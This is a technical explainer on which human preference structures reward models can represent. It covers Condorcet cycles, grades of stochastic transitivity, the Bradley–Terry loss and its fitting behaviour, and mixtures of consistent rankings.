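# Which human preferences can a preference model represent? Cycles, context and the limits of expressiveness

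## Preference structures and what it means to represent them

A preference model is a function that gives the probability that people will prefer one option to another. Psychologists and statisticians have used such models for about a century to study choice and to rank chess players and sports teams. AI developers use them mostly to train language models, the systems behind chatbots. Few people can write down a rule for what makes an answer good, but most can say which of two answers they prefer. Developers can fit a preference model to many such choices and then use it instead of people to judge new answers.

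The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. A reward model is a preference model that gives each response a single score, with higher scores for preferred responses. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses get higher scores. If people's choices contain a pattern that the reward model cannot represent, the language model cannot learn it from this last step.

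The best-known preference pattern that single scores cannot represent is a cycle. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no three scores can match all three preferences. Researchers have therefore proposed several richer kinds of preference model. Whether these are worth using depends on which patterns each can express, which patterns human judgements contain, and how well a model can learn them.

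### From single choices to a preference matrix

A preference model is trained on prompts, each with two responses and a person's choice between them. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) showed people queries from their own ChatGPT history, each with two responses side by side, and asked which response they would rather receive. The five answers ranged from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". The dataset contained 821 judgements from 87 people, including 148 ties. Standard reward-model training ignores the strength of a preference and only raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's.

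If many people compare the same few responses to the same prompt, their choices estimate a preference matrix. This is the table whose entry $p_{ij}$ is the probability that a person prefers response $i$ to response $j$. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons*, use the same table for any set of options, with $p_{ij} + p_{ji} = 1$ and one half on the diagonal. Here is one for three responses:

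| Row preferred to column | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

It is often easier to work with the preference score, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, define as the log-odds of the preference:

$$s_{ij} = \log \frac{p_{ij}}{1 - p_{ij}}$$

A probability of 0.75 means odds of 3 to 1 and a score of log 3, about 1.10. A probability of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1 and a score of about 2.20. Swapping the two responses flips the sign, so if A against B scores 1.10, B against A scores −1.10. A table of scores with this property is called skew-symmetric. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists skew-symmetry as an assumption. It follows if $p_{ij}$ and $p_{ji}$ sum to one, but it can fail in raw data when people favour whichever response they see first.

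In this example the scores also add up, because 1.10 for A over B plus 1.10 for B over C equals the 2.20 for A over C. A reward model that gives A, B and C the numbers 2.20, 1.10 and 0 therefore recovers the whole matrix, but the scores in most matrices don't add up this way.

### The Condorcet paradox

The standard example of a matrix that a single number per response cannot represent comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who described it in 1785 as a voting problem. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) restate it for language models in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*. In the example, a population consists of three equal groups. One ranks the responses A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and the third ranks them C, A, B.

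Two thirds of people prefer A to B, because the A-B-C and C-A-B groups both rank A above B. Two thirds prefer B to C (the A-B-C and B-C-A groups), and two thirds prefer C to A (the B-C-A and C-A-B groups).

| Row preferred to column | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| B | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| C | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Each step around the cycle has a preference score of log 2, about 0.69. Every person in the population has a consistent ranking, but the group's majority preferences form a cycle, known as a Condorcet cycle.

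This population also has no Condorcet winner, meaning a response that a majority prefers to each of the others. A Condorcet winner can still exist when other responses form a cycle. Liu and colleagues give a four-response matrix in which three responses form a cycle and the fourth narrowly beats each of them, with probabilities of 0.53, 0.52 and 0.51.

Different populations can produce the same matrix. Si (2026) points out in *Is Complexity the Problem?* that a 60% share for one option could mean that everybody chooses it 60% of the time, or that 60% of people always choose it and the rest never do. Similarly, the two-thirds cycle can come from three groups with fixed rankings, or from identical people who each choose A over B, B over C and C over A two-thirds of the time. Whether individuals do have such cyclic preferences is an old question in psychology.

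### Grades of consistency

Several conditions lie between a cycle and a perfect fit to one number per response. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) concisely defines most of them. In the table, "beats" means "wins more than half of the time". Each condition implies all those above it, and each example satisfies its own condition but fails the one below.

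| Condition | What it requires | Example: A over B, B over C, A over C |
|---|---|---|
| No cycles | No circle of options in which each beats the next | 0.5, 0.7, 0.3 |
| Weak stochastic transitivity | If $p_{ij}$ and $p_{jk}$ are at least 1/2, so is $p_{ik}$ | 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | In that case $p_{ik}$ is at least the smaller of the two | 0.84, 0.58, 0.61 |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | In that case $p_{ik}$ is at least the larger of the two | Needs four options (below) |
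| Score difference | $p_{ij} = F(w_i - w_j)$ for some scores $w$ and a non-decreasing curve $F$ | 0.75, 0.75, 0.90 |

Having no cycles and being weakly transitive differ only when there are ties. In the first example, B beats C and C beats A, so B should beat A, but the two tie. Okahara and colleagues count this as intransitive even though there is no strict cycle. Without ties, the two conditions are equivalent, and checking triples is enough, because any cycle then contains a cycle of three, as Liu and colleagues show. Much of the theory assumes there are no ties. Liu and colleagues do so in parts of their analysis, reasoning that an odd number of judges cannot split evenly.

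The figures 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 come from Si. A is clearly better than B and B is clearly better than C, yet people are close to undecided between A and C. One explanation is that A and C are hard to compare. Si expresses this with a formula in which the choice probability depends on

$$\frac{u(x) - u(y)}{c(x,y)}$$

where $u$ is the value of an option and $c$ is the difficulty of comparing that particular pair. If $c$ can be any positive number for each pair, the formula covers exactly the matrices with weak transitivity. If $c$ has to behave like a distance, so that A and C cannot be harder to compare than A–B and B–C put together, it covers exactly those with moderate transitivity. Strong transitivity leaves no room for pair-specific difficulty at all. So a single scale of value survives in all three cases, and a reward model could rank the options correctly in each.

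The example for moderate transitivity comes from a snack-choice experiment by Clithero, which Si reanalyses. People chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over Fruit Snacks 58%, and KitKat over Fruit Snacks only 61%. Strong transitivity would require at least 84% for the last pair. Si finds that differences in taste between people explain the shortfall well, without assuming that any of the comparisons are hard.

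Strong transitivity still falls short of a score difference, and seeing why takes four options. Shah and colleagues give this matrix, in eighths:

| Row preferred to column | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 |

If scores $w$ produced this matrix, then $w_A - w_B > w_C - w_D$, because A beats B by more than C beats D (6 against 5). Adding $w_B - w_C$ to both sides gives $w_A - w_C > w_B - w_D$, so A should beat C by at least as much as B beats D. But the matrix has 7 for A over C and 8 for B over D. The contradiction remains after small changes to the entries, so it does not depend on the probabilities of exactly one.

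Shah and colleagues give an example of car buying that would produce such numbers. Buyers always take the more economical car if the gap in fuel economy is large, and otherwise they take the more comfortable one. No single scale captures both considerations. Shah and colleagues also cite experiments in which strong transitivity usually held but score-difference models failed. People who rank AI systems nevertheless tend to start from the score-difference form, which is the strictest condition. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024), for example, uses it to compare chatbots.

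Fixing the curve $F$ in advance is an even stricter condition. Under the logistic curve that reward models normally use, if A is preferred to B with probability 0.75 and B to C with probability 0.75, then A must be preferred to C with probability 0.90. A probability of 0.80 would satisfy strong transitivity and fit some other curve, but not the logistic one.

### Three meanings of "represent"

Whether a model can represent a set of preferences depends on what "represent" means. In the least demanding sense, the model only has to pick the right winner of every pair. The record of these winners, without margins, is called a tournament. Liu and colleagues use this sense when they say that a reward model captures a preference if it always gives the higher score to the response most people prefer. They prove that, assuming no ties, this is possible exactly when these majority preferences contain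 no cycles. For the Condorcet cycle, any ranking gets at most two of the three pairs right.

In a stricter sense, a model represents preferences only if it matches every probability. In the earlier example, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, a logistic reward model that fits A over B and B over C exactly multiplies their odds, 9 times 9. It therefore predicts odds of 81 to 1 for A over C, a probability of about 0.99 instead of 0.6. The model picks the right winner but greatly overstates the preference for A. The two senses are easy to confuse when reading across papers. The impossibility result of Liu and colleagues is about winners, while Zhang and colleagues use "fully expressive" to mean that their model can match every preference score.

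The third meaning concerns choices from larger sets. One simple rule, named after the psychologist Duncan Luce, gives each option a weight and makes its chance of being chosen equal to its share of the total weight. The first matrix above corresponds to weights of 9, 3 and 1, so the rule predicts that people offered all three responses choose A with probability 9/13, about 69%. Pairwise probabilities alone, without such a rule, do not determine how people choose from larger sets. For example, a population in which all six rankings of A, B and C are equally common has 0.5 in every cell of its preference matrix, and so does a population in which half the people rank them A, B, C and half C, B, A. When offered all three responses, the first population chooses each equally often, but nobody in the second chooses B.

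The discussion so far assumes one fixed preference between two responses. Context-dependent preferences break that assumption, and the term is used in three ways. First, the preference can change with the question asked. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) had annotators judge which of two answers looked more like a real user's and, separately, which they would rather endorse, so each question has its own preference matrix. Second, the preference can change with the pair compared. For example, an option's advantage may be clear against a similar rival but harder to see against a very different one. A preference matrix can record this because every pair has its own entry. Third, the preference can change with the other options on offer, which no matrix of pairs can record. For example, adding a third response may shift people's choice between A and B.

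### Representing a structure and learning it

A model that could represent the true probabilities still has to estimate them from a limited number of noisy choices. Suppose the truth is the Condorcet cycle, in which two-thirds of people prefer the winner of each pair, and a different set of three people judges each pair. The majority of three picks the true winner of a pair with probability 20/27, about 74%, so all three pairs come out right only about 41% of the time. If people are instead indifferent between the three responses, each pair is a coin toss and two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles, so a cycle appears a quarter of the time. Counting cycles in either direction, a sample this small is only about 1.7 times as likely to show a cycle when the two-thirds cycle is real as when people are indifferent.

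Formal tests of transitivity are useful but limited. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) notes that existing tests typically assume transitivity and look for evidence against it, so failing to reject transitivity on a small dataset doesn't confirm it. The theory behind those tests also requires every preference probability to differ from one half, which may not hold for responses of similar quality.

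Individual judgements are also noisy. Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same side 68% of the time (74% where they had first said "much better", 59% where they had said "slightly better"). The sample is small, but disagreement between people is of similar size. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. The paper treats this as a practical ceiling for models trained on the labels, but a model can exceed it. If two thirds of people prefer A, for example, two random people agree only 56% of the time, while a model that always picks A matches a random person 67% of the time.

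A more basic worry is that some of these answers may not express preferences at all. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often answer without holding an opinion, or form one on the spot from contextual cues. In their analysis, filtering out highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that interface design and training can systematically shift the preferences people express even when the underlying reward stays the same. If so, a cycle in the data might partly reflect how the question was asked.

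Permissive models are harder to estimate. Shah and colleagues study $n$ options with a single comparison per pair. If the true matrix satisfies strong transitivity, the best achievable average squared error per entry shrinks roughly as $1/n$. If it satisfies only moderate or weak transitivity, the worst-case error stays above a fixed constant however large $n$ becomes. This is because at least $n^2/8$ entries can each take any value between 1/2 and 1 without constraining one another, so comparing one pair gives no information about the rest. This result treats the options as labels with no content. A preference model for language uses the text of the responses and can apply what it learns from one pair to similar pairs, but its ability to learn then depends on assumptions about the text.

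## The Bradley–Terry model: one score for each response

Most reward models are forms of the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option a score and turns the difference between two scores into a preference probability. If responses $i$ and $j$ have scores $r_i$ and $r_j$, the probability that people prefer $i$ is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

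Here $\sigma$ is the logistic curve, so the preference score of $i$ over $j$ is $r_i - r_j$. Adding the same amount to every score does not change the predictions, so only differences between scores have meaning.

The idea behind the model goes back to at least 1927, when the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed that each option makes an impression whose strength varies from moment to moment, and that a person picks whichever option makes the stronger impression at the time. Thurstone assumed that this variation followed a normal distribution. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the logistic version to Ernst Zermelo, who called the scores "playing strengths" in 1929. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952.

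### The training loss and why developers adopted it

To train a reward model, developers minimise the average of the following loss over their comparisons, where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the response the person chose and $y_l$ the one they rejected:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

If the model scores the chosen response 1.10 above the other, it gives that choice a 75% probability, and the loss is 0.29. If it scores the chosen response 1.10 below the other, the probability is 25% and the loss is 1.39.

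*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as the most common objective for reward models and notes that it needs no absolute labels. People choose between two answers instead of scoring each one. The reward model is usually a language model with a final layer that outputs one number.

The Bradley–Terry model also uses fewer numbers. A preference matrix for ten responses has 45 probabilities, while the model describes it with nine score differences. The network can score each response on its own instead of processing every pair, and the score provides the single number that reinforcement learning needs to maximise.

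Chatbot rankings and reward models both use the Bradley–Terry formula, but in very different conditions. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, cite a chatbot ranking with 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, or over 26,000 per model, which is plenty to estimate a score for each. In reward modelling, a response typically appears in only one comparison, and the reward model must also score responses that nobody has compared. It therefore learns to compute the score from the text, so that what it learns from one response carries over to similar ones.

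### Why a cycle rules out every scoring

By the no-cycle theorem of Liu and colleagues, when there are no ties, some way of scoring the responses agrees with every majority preference if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. The theorem covers every kind of scoring, including Bradley–Terry.

One direction is easy, since scores can't fall at every step around a cycle and still end where they began.

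For the other direction, we first arrange the responses in a chain where each beats the next, which is always possible when there are no ties. We add the responses one at a time, placing each new one directly in front of the first response in the chain that it beats, or at the end if it beats none. Everything ahead of that spot beats the new response, so each response in the chain still beats the next. If there is no cycle, each response also beats everything further down, because a later response that beat an earlier one would form a cycle with the part of the chain between them. Any scores that decrease along the chain therefore rank every pair correctly.

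A similar argument shows that every cycle contains a cycle of three. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If D beats B, then B, C and D form a cycle. If B beats D, then A, B and D form one. In a longer cycle, comparing two responses that are two steps apart gives either a cycle of three or a cycle with one fewer response, and repeating this eventually gives a cycle of three.

The theorem does not establish how often cycles occur, but Liu and colleagues also prove that, under some standard assumptions, cycles become nearly certain as the number of responses grows.

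### What training does with a cycle

Take the Condorcet cycle from the previous section, where two thirds of people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Suppose a developer has unlimited comparisons, spread equally over the three pairs. The slope of the average loss with respect to $r_i$ is proportional to

$$\sum_{j \neq i} \big(\sigma(r_i - r_j) - p_{ij}\big)$$

This is zero at the best fit, so each response's predicted win rate, averaged over its rivals, equals its actual average. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) proves this for any preferences. In the cycle, every response wins two thirds of the time against one rival and one third against the other, which averages to one half. Equal scores predict exactly this average, and because the loss is convex in the scores, no other scores fit better.

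With equal scores the model predicts 50% for every pair, and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.693. A preference model that could set each pair's probability separately would predict two thirds and reach

$$-\tfrac{2}{3}\log\tfrac{2}{3} - \tfrac{1}{3}\log\tfrac{1}{3} \approx 0.637$$

Fitting only two of the pairs perfectly gives a higher average loss than giving all three responses the same score. Scores of 1.39, 0.69 and 0 for A, B and C correctly predict that two thirds of people prefer A to B and two thirds prefer B to C. But they also predict that 80% prefer A to C, when only a third do. The loss on that pair is 1.147, which raises the average to 0.807, compared with 0.693 for equal scores. So training makes the scores equal, which removes all three preferences instead of keeping two.

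Accuracy on a three-cycle is also limited. A strict ranking can match the majority on at most two of the three pairs (A, B, C matches two, while C, B, A matches only one), so no reward model can get more than 66.7% of the pairs right. Equal scores give no winner, so in practice small accidental differences would decide. This limit applies when the test counts majority verdicts on three-cycles, as in the cyclic test data that Zhang and colleagues use for their own model. If the test instead counts individual people's choices, a ranking can at best match two thirds of people on two pairs and one third on the other, or 55.6% overall, while a model that represents the cycle gets 66.7%.

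A richer representation of the text does not reduce the avoidable loss in this example. A reward model first turns each response into a list of numbers, its representation, and then scores that list. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) works through the same cycle and splits the avoidable loss into the part from losing information when different responses get the same list and the part from forcing the remaining preferences onto one scale. If A and C get the same list, the avoidable loss is about 0.057, all from lost information. If all three responses get different lists, the loss is still about 0.057, but it all comes from using a single scale.

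Dong and colleagues argue that richer representations lose less information but expose more cycles. In their experiments, which include real preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total loss was often lowest for representations of intermediate size. If a richer representation keeps every distinction the coarser one makes, the scoring step can ignore the extra detail, so the best possible fit can't get worse. The higher loss at larger sizes therefore probably comes from fitting with limited data.

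### Consistent preferences in the wrong order

Bradley–Terry scores can put options in the wrong order even when the preferences contain no cycles. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) gives an example with three options. Option 1 beats each of the others with probability $\gamma$, and option 2 beats option 3 with probability $\delta$, where both probabilities are above one half. These preferences are transitive and the correct order is 1, 2, 3, but for some values of $\gamma$ and $\delta$ the best-fitting scores put option 2 first.

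A theorem in *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) explains this. With unlimited data and every pair compared equally often, the fitted scores rank the options by average win rate, a rule voting theorists call the Borda count. This follows from the condition on the slope, which makes each option's predicted average win rate equal its actual one at the best fit. An option with a higher score has a higher predicted win rate against every rival, so its average is higher too. In the family above, option 1 has an average win rate of $\gamma$ and option 2 has $(1 - \gamma + \delta)/2$, so option 2 ranks first whenever $\delta > 3\gamma - 1$. For $\gamma = 0.6$, that requires $\delta$ above 0.8. Once $\gamma$ reaches two thirds, option 2 can't rank first.

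*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with $\gamma = 0.6$ and $\delta = 1$. Five people rank three colours. Three of them rank blue first, then red, then green, and the other two rank red first, then green, then blue. Blue beats each of the other colours by three votes to two, so it is the Condorcet winner, and everybody prefers red to green. The average win rates are 0.7 for red, 0.6 for blue and 0.2 for green. Solving for the best fit gives scores of 0.31 for red, 0 for blue and −1.24 for green, with these predictions:

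| Pair | Actual probability | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| Blue over red | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Blue over green | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Red over green | 1.00 | 0.82 |

Red gains from its landslide against green, and the model can't credit that landslide to the red–green pair alone.

Unlike with the cycle, a reward model could name all three winners correctly here, using any scores that put blue above red above green. Fitting selects different scores because the loss depends on probabilities as well as winners. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) shows that the fitted order is correct if the preferences satisfy strong stochastic transitivity and the data cover all pairs equally, but may be wrong under weak stochastic transitivity. The colours satisfy moderate but not strong transitivity, since blue beats green by less than red does.

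Changing the fitting procedure can therefore correct the order. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) replaces the usual loss with a linear programme, a method for finding numbers that satisfy a list of inequalities. The list includes an inequality for each majority verdict, and if a majority ranking exists, every solution respects it. However, the rewards are weighted sums of the responses' features, so sometimes there is no solution. With a single feature, for example, a weighted sum can never rank a response with a middling value first.

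*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a simpler fix. When several people judge the same pair, the developer replaces their votes with a single label for the majority's choice. The fitted model then ranks responses by how many rivals they beat, so blue ranks first with two wins to red's one.

Xiao and colleagues also argue that ordinary training often does this already, because developers usually pay for only one judgement per pair. Every probability in the data is then 0 or 1, and they prove that the fit recovers a consistent ranking or a Condorcet winner if the labels contain one. But the labels may not contain the population's ranking. Suppose we pick one of the five people at random for each pair of colours and record their judgement. The labels give the majority's ranking 36% of the time and put red first 40% of the time. In the remaining 24% they form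 a cycle, even though all five people and the majority are consistent. A reward model that learns from many similar prompts will tend to average over such labels, which probably produces something close to the average win rate again.

Whether choosing red is a mistake is also debatable. *Jackpot!* calls the result counterintuitive, but red is nobody's last choice, while two of the five people put blue last, so someone looking for a compromise might well prefer red. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out a clearer drawback, which is that annotators can gain by misreporting their preferences. If the three people who favour blue falsely claim to like red least, red's average win rate drops to 0.4 and blue wins.

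### Scores that depend on which pairs people compared

The results above mostly assume that every pair appears equally often. If some pairs appear more often than others, the fitted scores can change even though people's preferences stay the same. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates this with a Condorcet cycle. If the dataset for the two-thirds version leaves out all comparisons between A and C, the model fits the other two pairs perfectly and ranks A highest. It then predicts an 80% preference for A over C, although the true figure is 33%.

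Munos and colleagues prove that whenever the best Bradley–Terry fit doesn't match the true preferences exactly, fitting to some other mix of the same responses gives different score differences. The mix matters in practice because the responses people compare usually come from a language model that changes during training. A preference model that predicts each pair separately doesn't have this problem in principle, though it still needs data on the relevant pairs.

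Tang and colleagues show that when some pairs appear far more often than others, a fitted Bradley–Terry model can rank responses in the wrong order even if the preferences are strongly transitive. If the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right, however, the same scores fit every pair, so with enough data the fitted scores don't depend on how often each pair appears.

### Maximising a reward that is exactly right

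Munos and colleagues also give an example in which the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly, but maximising the reward still leads to a response that people like slightly less. Three responses have scores of 0, $\log 9$ and $\log 2$. People prefer the second to the first with probability 9/10, the third to the first with probability 2/3, and the second to the third with probability 9/11. If its choice is unrestricted, a language model should always give the second response, whether the aim is to maximise reward or preference.

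Now suppose the language model can only give the second response if it gives the first one twice as often. This is an extreme version of something common, since developers usually penalise a language model for moving far from its original behaviour. The model could give the first response two thirds of the time and the second one third, for an average reward of $\tfrac{1}{3}\log 9$, about 0.73. Or it could always give the third response, for a reward of $\log 2$, about 0.69. The mixture has the higher reward, but the chance that people prefer the third response to a draw from the mixture is

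$$\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{2}{11} = \tfrac{50}{99}$$

This is just over one half. The two goals differ because average reward includes the full value of a very high score, while a win counts once however large the margin. The difference here is tiny, and a developer might reasonably want to give extra credit for excellent answers. Still, even a reward model that represents every preference perfectly does not determine what the language model should maximise.

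### When one score is enough

Sun and colleagues defend reward models by arguing that developers mostly need them to rank responses in the right order. If a developer generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest score, any transformation of the scores that preserves their order gives the same result. They also prove that, if a sufficiently smooth true reward exists, a neural network trained with the Bradley–Terry loss can learn it up to an additive constant as the amount of data grows.

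By the same argument, the Bradley–Terry loss isn't necessary. Sun and colleagues propose training an ordinary classifier to predict, for each response separately, whether people chose it, and using its output as the reward. They compared the approaches in more than 12,000 runs covering six language models and two datasets, and found that the classifiers worked well. But the classifier still gives each response one number, so it can't represent cycles either.

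The order of the scores is enough for picking the best of several candidates, but their size matters when reinforcement learning has to balance reward against a penalty. In the example from Munos and colleagues, replacing the scores 0, $\log 9$ and $\log 2$ with 0, 2 and 1 keeps the order but reverses the decision, because the mixture now averages 0.67, which is less than the third response's score of 1.

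Another defence does not require the model to match majorities. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues judge RLHF by the average benefit to users with different preferences. Earlier work had found that RLHF could fall very far short of the best achievable average. They analyse a version that clips the rewards, limiting how extreme they can be, and conclude that RLHF does decently by this standard.

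The most direct evidence on whether the Bradley–Terry model is adequate comes from Tang and colleagues, who tested it on eight datasets and rejected it on all of them. Seven of the datasets record games and sports, and the eighth is Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two chatbots. For the first seven, they fitted ratings to half of each dataset and checked whether those ratings helped to predict the other half, beyond what a fresh Bradley–Terry fit could do. The ratings shouldn't help if the model is right. For Chatbot Arena, they used a variant of this test.

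They then compared how well different methods predicted each next result. Elo, the chess rating system, keeps one score per player and updates it after every game. One alternative gives each player a vector of numbers and can represent cycles, and another simply records the win rate of every pair. Lower loss is better:

| Dataset | Games per player | One score (Elo) | Vector | Separate pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
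| StarCraft | 39 | 0.571 | 0.583 | 0.675 |
| Tennis | 53 | 0.624 | 0.637 | 0.682 |
| Hearthstone | 4,626 | 0.690 | 0.685 | 0.685 |
| Chatbot Arena | 23,157 | 0.661 | 0.661 | 0.662 |

Tang and colleagues explain the pattern by splitting a method's total loss into the error of the best model of its type and the extra error from learning that model from data. With few games per player, the second part dominates and the simple model does better. With many games per player, the richer models can do better, as they do slightly on Hearthstone, a card game.

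Chatbot Arena shows almost no difference, even with about 1.5 million comparisons. With that much data, a statistical test can detect departures from Bradley–Terry that are too small to affect predictions much. Rejecting the model doesn't imply cycles either, since transitive preferences like those for the colours would also fail the test. However, these results average each of 129 chatbots over many prompts, which could hide cycles among the responses to a particular prompt. Data on individual responses are far sparser, which favours a simple model unless a richer one can learn the extra structure from the text.

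## Mixtures of consistent rankings: how a group can prefer in a circle

A reward model treats everyone's choices as if they came from one noisy judge, so it cannot represent a Condorcet cycle, even though each person's ranking is consistent. One alternative is to still assume that each person's ranking is consistent but let rankings differ from person to person.

### Random utility models

Economists and psychologists call this a random utility model. It gives each possible ranking $R$ of the options a probability $P(R)$. The probability that people prefer $i$ to $j$ is then the total probability of the rankings that put $i$ higher:

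$$p_{ij} = \sum_{R\,:\,i \text{ above } j} P(R)$$

The name comes from another description of the same model, in which every option has a random value, or utility, and people choose whichever has the higher value at that moment. *Primary Facets Of Order Polytopes* (2015) credits Block and Marschak with showing in 1960 that the two descriptions allow the same preference probabilities.

The rankings can belong to different people, as in Condorcet's example, or to one person at different times. *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows* (Davis-Stober, Doignon and colleagues, 2017) describes the second case, in which a person who is unsure of their preferences draws one ranking from a range of possible ones each time someone asks.

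Random utility models can reproduce the winners in any tournament, however many cycles it contains, because a group of people with consistent rankings can have any pattern of majorities. To build such a group, we add two people for each pair in which $i$ should beat $j$. One ranks $i$ first, $j$ second and the remaining options below them in some order. The other ranks those remaining options first, in the opposite order, followed by $i$ and then $j$. The two people agree that $i$ is better than $j$ and disagree about every other pair, so they change only that one result. With $n$ options this construction takes $n(n-1)$ people and gives each winner a share of $1/2 + 1/(n(n-1))$, which is two thirds for three options but only 51.1% for ten.

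### Mixtures of Bradley–Terry models

Ten options have 3,628,800 possible rankings, which is far too many to estimate a probability for each. A more practical model divides people into a few groups, each with its own Bradley–Terry scores. If group $k$ makes up a share $\pi_k$ of the population and gives option $i$ the score $\theta_{ik}$, then

$$p_{ij} = \sum_k \pi_k\, \sigma(\theta_{ik} - \theta_{jk})$$

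Three equal groups with Condorcet's three rankings produce a cycle in this model too. If each group's scores are $2s$, $s$ and 0 from best to worst, every step of the cycle has probability $(2\sigma(s) + \sigma(-2s))/3$. That probability is above one half for any positive $s$. It is about 60% when $s = \log 9$ and approaches two thirds as $s$ grows.

Two groups can be enough. With two fixed rankings and no noise, the larger group would win every disagreement, so there could be no cycle. With noise, strength of preference matters as well as numbers. Suppose 60% of people mildly favour the order A, C, B, and 40% strongly favour the reverse, B, C, A:

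| Pair | Larger group (60%) | Smaller group (40%) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.90 | 0.003 | 0.54 |
| B over C | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| C over A | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.53 |

The larger group only weakly prefers one option when comparing B with C or C with A, so the smaller group determines the overall preference in both cases. A and B are so far apart that both groups are nearly certain which they prefer, so the larger group determines the result. Each group follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, but their combined preferences form a cycle.

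A mixture of more groups can represent more patterns of choice. McFadden and Train (2000), in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, prove that mixtures of multinomial logit models can approximate essentially any random utility model. The multinomial logit model is Luce's rule with weights of $e^{\text{score}}$, and it reduces to the Bradley–Terry model for two options. The theorem requires a limit on the number of options in a set, utilities that vary continuously with the characteristics of the options and the people, and no chance of ties. Under these conditions, for any margin of error, some mixture of logit models gives choice probabilities within that margin of the random utility model's for every permitted set of options.

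For a fixed list of options, a mixture of Bradley–Terry models can approximate any random utility model. We can use one group for each ranking and space its scores so widely that the group almost never departs from its ranking. Such mixtures can't go beyond random utility models, because each group's choices come from a distribution over rankings.

The theorem does not specify how many groups or features a good approximation needs, and McFadden and Train warn that the data may not determine the model's parameters. But they cite simulations in which a few groups captured quite complex differences in taste.

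The features also limit what a mixture can represent. Chang, Narita and Saito (2022), in *Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models*, show that when each group's scores are weighted sums of fixed features, the mixture can approximate every random utility model only if the options' feature vectors are affinely independent. This means, for example, that no three of them lie on a line and no four on a plane. Suppose three responses differ only in length. A weighted sum can put the longest or the shortest first but not the medium one, so no mixture of groups can represent a population that prefers medium length. McFadden and Train avoid this by allowing new features, such as the square of the length. With $d$ fixed features, at most $d+1$ responses can be affinely independent, so a mixture that only reweights those features will miss some preferences when there are more than $d+1$ responses.

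### How strong a cycle can be

Mixtures can produce any pattern of winners but not any set of probabilities. Consider the three statements "A is above B", "B is above C" and "C is above A". No ranking satisfies all three, because they form a circle. No ranking violates all three either, because then the reverse statements would form one. Every ranking therefore satisfies one or two of them, and averaging over the population gives

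$$1 \le p_{AB} + p_{BC} + p_{CA} \le 2$$

This is the triangle inequality, which researchers usually write as $p_{AB} + p_{BC} - p_{AC} \le 1$. The Condorcet cycle, with two thirds at each step, adds up to 2, which is exactly the upper limit for a cycle. A cycle with 0.7 at each step would add up to 2.1, so no population of consistent people can produce it. If reliable data showed such a cycle, some of the choices could not come from rankings that stay the same whichever pair people see.

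An uneven cycle can have one very strong step. In a cycle of three, for example, the steps can have probabilities of 0.98, 0.51 and 0.51. Longer cycles can be stronger at every step. A ranking can satisfy at most three of the four steps in a cycle of four, so all four steps can have probabilities as high as 3/4.

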